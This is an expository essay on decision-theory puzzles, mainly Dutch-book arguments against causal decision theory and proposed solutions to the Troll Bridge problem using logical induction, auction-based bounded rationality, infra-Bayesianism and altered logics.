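Demski first made the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, using the Death in Damascus problem. Death has predicted which city the agent will be in and will meet her there. She can stay in Damascus or run to another city, and she does each with probability 1/2. A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed, so she expects a 50% chance of escaping whichever city she chooses. As she chooses, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if she survives. She values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she accepts. Once she has acted, she goes back to her ordinary probabilities, which give her no chance of surviving. The bookmaker then offers her 0.5 to promise him 3 if she survives, and she accepts this too. The two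 payments of 3 cancel, so she loses 0.5 whatever happens.

A commenter doubted that this would work in every problem, and gave a version of the cosmic-ray case in which the left path is worth 0, the right path −10 and a ray strike −1,000. The agent's counterfactual expectation for going right is −10, but her conditional expectation is −1,010, because she would go right only if a ray had struck. If the bookmaker tried to exploit the difference with a bet that made the right path attractive, the difference would disappear, because going right would then be the sensible choice and no longer evidence of a ray. Demski answered with bets too small to affect her choice. Before she decides, she pays a millionth of a unit for a promise of 2 units if she goes right and a ray has struck. While deciding, she accepts a tenth of a millionth to promise the 2 units back on the same condition. She loses nine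 tenths of a millionth on either path.

Demski later rebuilt the argument in this order, with a bet before the decision and the reverse bet during it. A small version of Newcomb's problem illustrates it. The transparent box holds 1 dollar, the opaque box holds 10 dollars or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. Suppose the agent thinks she is 10% likely to one-box. She expects 10 dollars conditional on one-boxing. If she holds the forecast fixed, as a CDT agent does, she expects 0.1 × 10 = 1 dollar from it. Let U be what she gets from the boxes.

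1. Before she decides, the bookmaker offers her a bet for 20 cents. If she one-boxes, it pays her U − 1 dollars, and if she two-boxes, it is void. She is not yet choosing, so she uses her ordinary probabilities and values the bet at 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.90 dollars. She buys it.
2. While she decides, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 10 cents.
3. When she considers one-boxing, she uses her counterfactual expectation for U, which is 1 dollar, so the bet seems worth nothing. When she considers two-boxing, the bet is void. She therefore prefers to sell whichever way she chooses.
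4. She has paid 20 cents and got 10 back, so she has lost 10 cents for certain.

An EDT agent who one-boxes keeps the bet, because she still expects it to pay 9 dollars.

The bookmaker uses only the agent's two expectations and her probability of one-boxing, which she also knows, so he doesn't need to know what she will choose. By the second offer she knows more about what she is going to do, but that doesn't justify her change of mind. She would sell the bet back whatever she chose, so she could have foreseen this and refused to buy it.

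*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. In its first scenario, an agent who follows CDT in a single choice loses money on average. The paper then extends this scenario to a sequence of choices in which the agent is certain to lose money.

Demski's argument works only for actions the agent might take. If the agent's probability of one-boxing were 0.1% instead of 10%, she would value a similar bet at about a cent, and the bookmaker could take only a fraction of that. He could take nothing from a CDT agent who is certain that she will two-box, because her two expectations differ only about the action she rules out. Demski replies that real agents are seldom certain of their choices, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to uncertain agents.

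The argument is most convincing when the agent is uncertain only because she hasn't finished thinking. Suppose instead that she has decided to two-box, and the 10% is the chance that a seizure makes her grab one box. If she distinguishes her decision from what her hand does, she can keep the bet as insurance against the seizure, and she isn't sure to lose. Demski answered a similar objection about random exploration by separating the agent from the theory. The agent may avoid the loss, but CDT, taken as advice about which action to perform, still recommends the deal. This is a weaker complaint than the original.

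It is also unclear how much a Dutch book should count against a theory. Demski raised this doubt himself, noting that EDT agents also make plans they later fail to carry out.

### Agreement in fact but not in every hypothesis

An agent won't cross the bridge if it makes its counterfactual expectations agree with its conditional ones by simply using the conditional ones. As a compromise, Demski proposes that the two should agree in situations that actually arise but may differ in situations that are only supposed in a proof.

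For example, an agent might expect 10 from crossing and 0 from staying, both counterfactually and conditionally, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Now suppose, as the Löbian argument does, that PA proves that crossing brings −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing then falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. In that case the agent would still cross, and the bridge would hold. The proof therefore wouldn't make its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem supplies no such proof, and the conditional expectation in fact stays at 10.

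One could try to design a troll that blows up the bridge whenever this agent crosses with a counterfactual expectation that differs from its conditional one. Demski thinks this makes the problem impossible rather than difficult. The troll would punish any agent that decides differently from EDT, and EDT agents don't cross, so no agent could cross safely.

A more basic objection is that the agent would be ignoring a proof it accepts, since it would walk onto the bridge while certain of the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Demski replies that the sentence is a material implication, which is true of any agent that stays off the bridge, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a counterfactual. The agent can give the sentence probability 1 without expecting an explosion from crossing. Demski wants a solution in which the agent gives probability 1 to everything it has proved.

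The axiom also prevents the agent from completely disregarding such a proof. If crossing would bring 10 but PA proves that crossing brings −10, the agent can't cross without getting both amounts, which is impossible. An agent certain of both claims would therefore be certain that it will stay, even though its code makes it cross. Since it does cross, one of the claims must be false. With this troll, the false claim would be PA's theorem, as long as PA is consistent, because the bridge would hold. So the agent crosses despite such a proof only if its theory has proved something false.

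But an agent should heed some proofs, such as an engineer's proof that a bridge can't carry its lorry. Demski answers that an agent can learn from experience that proved implications usually predict what happens, and still make an exception for a bridge that has never collapsed. This is reasonable after many crossings, but at the first bridge the agent can judge only from its initial beliefs whether the proof is like the engineer's or the troll's.

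A reader of Demski's post asked how the agent was supposed to reason about counterfactuals. If it uses a system of rules resembling ordinary logic, the original argument would work inside that system for a troll that blows up the bridge if the system is inconsistent. Demski agreed that this was a serious concern. His axiom is much too weak for the argument, but a learner that begins with weak rules could come to rely on stronger ones. He granted that the wrong initial beliefs could still keep his agent off the bridge. The reader also thought that if nobody can say which inference in Troll Bridge is wrong, an agent that learns to make good inferences should learn all of them. Demski believes the wrong inference is the step from "it is false that I cross safely" to "if I crossed, I would not be safe".

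### Whether experience can bring the two into agreement

Demski wants constraints strong enough to make the two kinds of expectation converge as the agent learns, but weak enough that the agent's counterfactuals don't have to follow every proof. He looks for them in a logical inductor, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). The inductor's traders would also buy and sell shares in counterfactuals.

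The difficulty appears in the small Newcomb's problem above. Some traders hold the forecast fixed, while others let it vary with the choice. If the agent is equally likely to take either action, the two groups expect these payoffs in dollars:

| | Forecast held fixed | Forecast varies with choice |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 5 | 10 |
| Two-box | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the first group has most of the money and so sets the prices. The second group buys a share in the one-boxing payoff at 5 and sells a share in the two-boxing payoff at 6. The agent one-boxes and gets 10, so the second group gains 5 on the first share. But the first group now concludes that the forecast was "one-box" and that the agent would have got 11 by two-boxing. The price of the second share rises to 11, and the second group loses 5 on it. The agent never finds out what two-boxing would have brought in that round, so nothing corrects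 the price. If the agent two-boxes instead, the gains and losses again cancel. The second group makes no money even though it was right about every payoff the agent received, and the agent learns nothing from the group's correct predictions.

Demski suspects that this is a general problem for permissive CDT, but leaves the question open. Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's belief. The agent may think that Omega fills the box only when she one-boxes as an experiment. If so, no experiment could show her what happens when she one-boxes for its own sake.

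Conditional bets would avoid the problem because they refund everyone's money if the condition turns out false. Whichever action the agent takes, the second group gains 5 on its bet about that action and gets a refund on its bet about the other. The group therefore grows richer every round, and the agent learns that one-boxing brings 10 and two-boxing brings 1.

The ordinary way to build a conditional bet restores the step that Demski wants to remove. A trader who wants to bet on an explosion if the agent crosses buys shares in "the agent crosses and the bridge explodes" and hedges with shares in "the agent stays". Once someone proves that crossing implies an explosion, shares in "the agent crosses safely" become worthless, so the conditional price of an explosion goes to 1. Demski would instead make the conditional bet a single contract that traders can't take apart. A trader who buys it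 because of a proof then profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes.

Demski's proposal means giving up the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability. Some philosophers have already done so to condition on events of probability zero, but they still accept the formula wherever it gives an answer. Demski's contracts could give a different value even there. They would probably need the chicken rule as well, because the agent learns nothing from refunded bets about an action it never takes. He doesn't think the rule would bring back the Troll Bridge argument, since an agent that crosses may have done so because the contracts favoured crossing.

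Demski has shown how an agent could cross the bridge without being open to the bookmaker, but not how to build an agent that learns to cross. He wrote that he had regarded the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled" for about a year, apart from the mathematics, but the unfinished mathematics includes nearly everything needed to tell whether the proposal works. He had not constructed the contracts, found the extra axioms, or proved that the two kinds of expectation converge. He expects them to converge because a lasting difference would give a patient agent a reason to test the action. This requires that the agent gets good feedback and isn't afraid of a trap, but an agent that expects the bridge to explode may well be afraid. He also left open how the agent would do in XOR blackmail and whether it would keep its decision rule if it could rewrite its own code.

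### Limiting the response to a proof

*Passing Troll Bridge* keeps the ordinary conditional expectations but weakens the link between proof and belief. In an ordinary logical inductor, traders can buy shares in a proved sentence without limit.

The modified market limits the size of each order based on the trader's wealth. If a trader would have five dollars left in the worst case and wants to buy a thousand shares, the market reduces the order to five shares. The rich trader who bets on safe crossings can then outweigh poorer traders who rely on a proof that crossing is bad.

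The post doesn't prove that this trader stays rich enough, so the agent's success still depends on that assumption. According to the post, every desirable property proved in *Logical Induction* still holds after the change, because the traders in those proofs can all keep their orders small.

The limit that lets an agent cross the bridge can also keep an agent from taking the ten in the five-and-ten problem, as the post's own example shows. Suppose a rich trader bets that wolves will maul the agent if it takes the ten. In the ordinary market, a proof that the ten brings ten dollars and no wolves lets a poor trader correct the price at once. With the limit, the rich trader can keep the price wrong despite the proof until the agent's occasional experiments with the ten have used up the trader's money.

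Demski objects that the looseness is unprincipled. If shares in a proved sentence sell for 99 cents, anyone who buys one is sure to gain a cent. By the usual standards for good beliefs, the price should rise to a dollar, but that makes the agent worse at crossing bridges. The only reason to keep the price lower is that we want the agent to cross. Under Demski's own proposal, the agent would be certain of proved sentences, and only its expectations about actions could depart from them. The sure-loss argument limits how far those expectations may depart, so he has some reason for this looseness besides wanting the agent to cross.

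### Judging hypotheses by the rewards they promise

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use expected payoffs for options the agent doesn't take. The agent faces a long sequence of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. The theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it, and the agent chooses an option and estimates its own reward. A rational agent must meet two conditions.

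- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The tests must show rewards that fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than it owns. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays what it promised and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 1 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.5 each time it wins, so it soon can't outbid the others. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that a run of bad luck doesn't permanently exclude it.

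One of the paper's examples shows why it helps to leave the rewards of untaken options undefined. Option *a* pays 0.5, and option *b* pays 1 if the agent's program chooses *a* in this problem and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact and took the best option would contradict itself: if it took *a*, then *b* would have been better, and if it took *b*, then *a* would have been. The inductive agent avoids this contradiction. It gets 0 whenever it takes *b*, so it settles on *a*, and its reasoning never uses the claim that *b* would have paid 1.

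The agent can use the same method on a long series of bridges with the troll that checks PA. To fit the payoffs between 0 and 1, let an explosion be worth 0, staying 0.5 and crossing safely 1.

1. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends crossing and promises 1.
2. If PA is consistent, every crossing brings 1, so this hypothesis keeps its promise in every test.
3. The agent can therefore estimate less than 1 in only finitely many rounds.
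4. Its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so its average reward must approach 1. Staying brings only 0.5, so the agent crosses in nearly every round.

This is an instance of a theorem in the paper. If some option always brings at least a certain reward when the agent takes it, and simple calculations can identify the option and the reward, the agent's average reward eventually reaches that level. Of the proposals here, this one most firmly guarantees that the agent crosses.

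A proof that crossing is bad can't stop the agent from crossing, because a hypothesis can only make promises about the option it recommends. A hypothesis that relies on the Löbian argument would recommend staying and promise 0.5. That promise would be accurate, but the hypothesis would lose the auction to the one that promises 1 for crossing. The theory therefore gives up the step from a proof to an expectation about an action the agent doesn't take.

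But a troll that punishes tests would blow up the bridge at every crossing, because the agent in the auction tests the winning hypothesis in every round. The agent would therefore be right not to cross.

The theory also comes close to what Demski wanted in other problems. Its agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that the agents generally choose as EDT recommends in similar problems. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though each cares only about the current round, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

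The guarantees hold only in the long run. They don't cover an agent's first bridge, or a bridge it will meet only once. The agent also has to keep testing any hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects, until the hypothesis's record of failures is bad enough. If a hypothesis recommends pressing the button that destroys the world and promises a reward of 1, the agent may have to press it to test the hypothesis.

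### Infra-Bayesianism

An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of its world, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result under those hypotheses. If one of these partial hypotheses is true, under suitable conditions the agent learns to do at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can. This doesn't require the agent to be certain of what PA proves, so the usual Troll Bridge argument doesn't apply.

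Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory, asked Demski in the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* for a simple problem where such an agent would fail because it didn't respect logic. Demski had none and said he wasn't claiming it would fail. He found it plausible that these agents would handle Troll Bridge by discarding any hypothesis that kept them off the bridge, though this might not show what the correct reasoning is. He also expects a very capable learner to reason logically internally, even if its learning rule doesn't mention logic, and one could then ask how that reasoning leads it to cross the bridge. Kosoy suggested studying the problem in an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but said she didn't know what would result.

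### Changing the logic

The remaining approaches change the agent's rules of proof. Jessica Taylor has modelled decision problems in linear logic, in which using a premise consumes it. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the premise that L has a proof twice, first to derive that a proof of "L has a proof" would yield a proof of P, and then to get a proof of "L has a proof". This derivation fails unless the logic allows the premise to be used twice.

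But an agent needs to use some facts more than once, such as the rules of arithmetic and the programs' code. Linear logic lets one mark these as reusable. If the agent's theory also marks facts about proofs as reusable, the Löbian argument is available again. To show that a linear-logic agent crosses, one would have to specify which facts it can reuse and show that it can still prove that crossing brings 10.

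Demski discusses another of Taylor's ideas, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism. It resembles Eisenstat's view that counterfactuals are largely up to the agent, but as Demski reads it, the agent also supposes an action by adding that action to what it knows. He thinks nearly any theory that treats supposing this way fails on Troll Bridge. If the agent knows that crossing yields −10 and adds that it crosses, it can validly infer that it gets −10.

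A theory can also escape Löb's theorem by being too weak for it. The logician Dan Willard constructed arithmetics that prove their own consistency for restricted kinds of proof. They avoid Gödel's theorem because they can't prove, for example, that any two numbers have a product. Suppose an agent reasons in such a theory and the troll checks the theory's consistency in the same restricted sense. The agent could prove that its theory is consistent, conclude from the code of U() that crossing yields 10, and cross. This works only if the theory is still strong enough to prove how both programs behave. The agent would also lose much of ordinary arithmetic, which it might need for other decisions.
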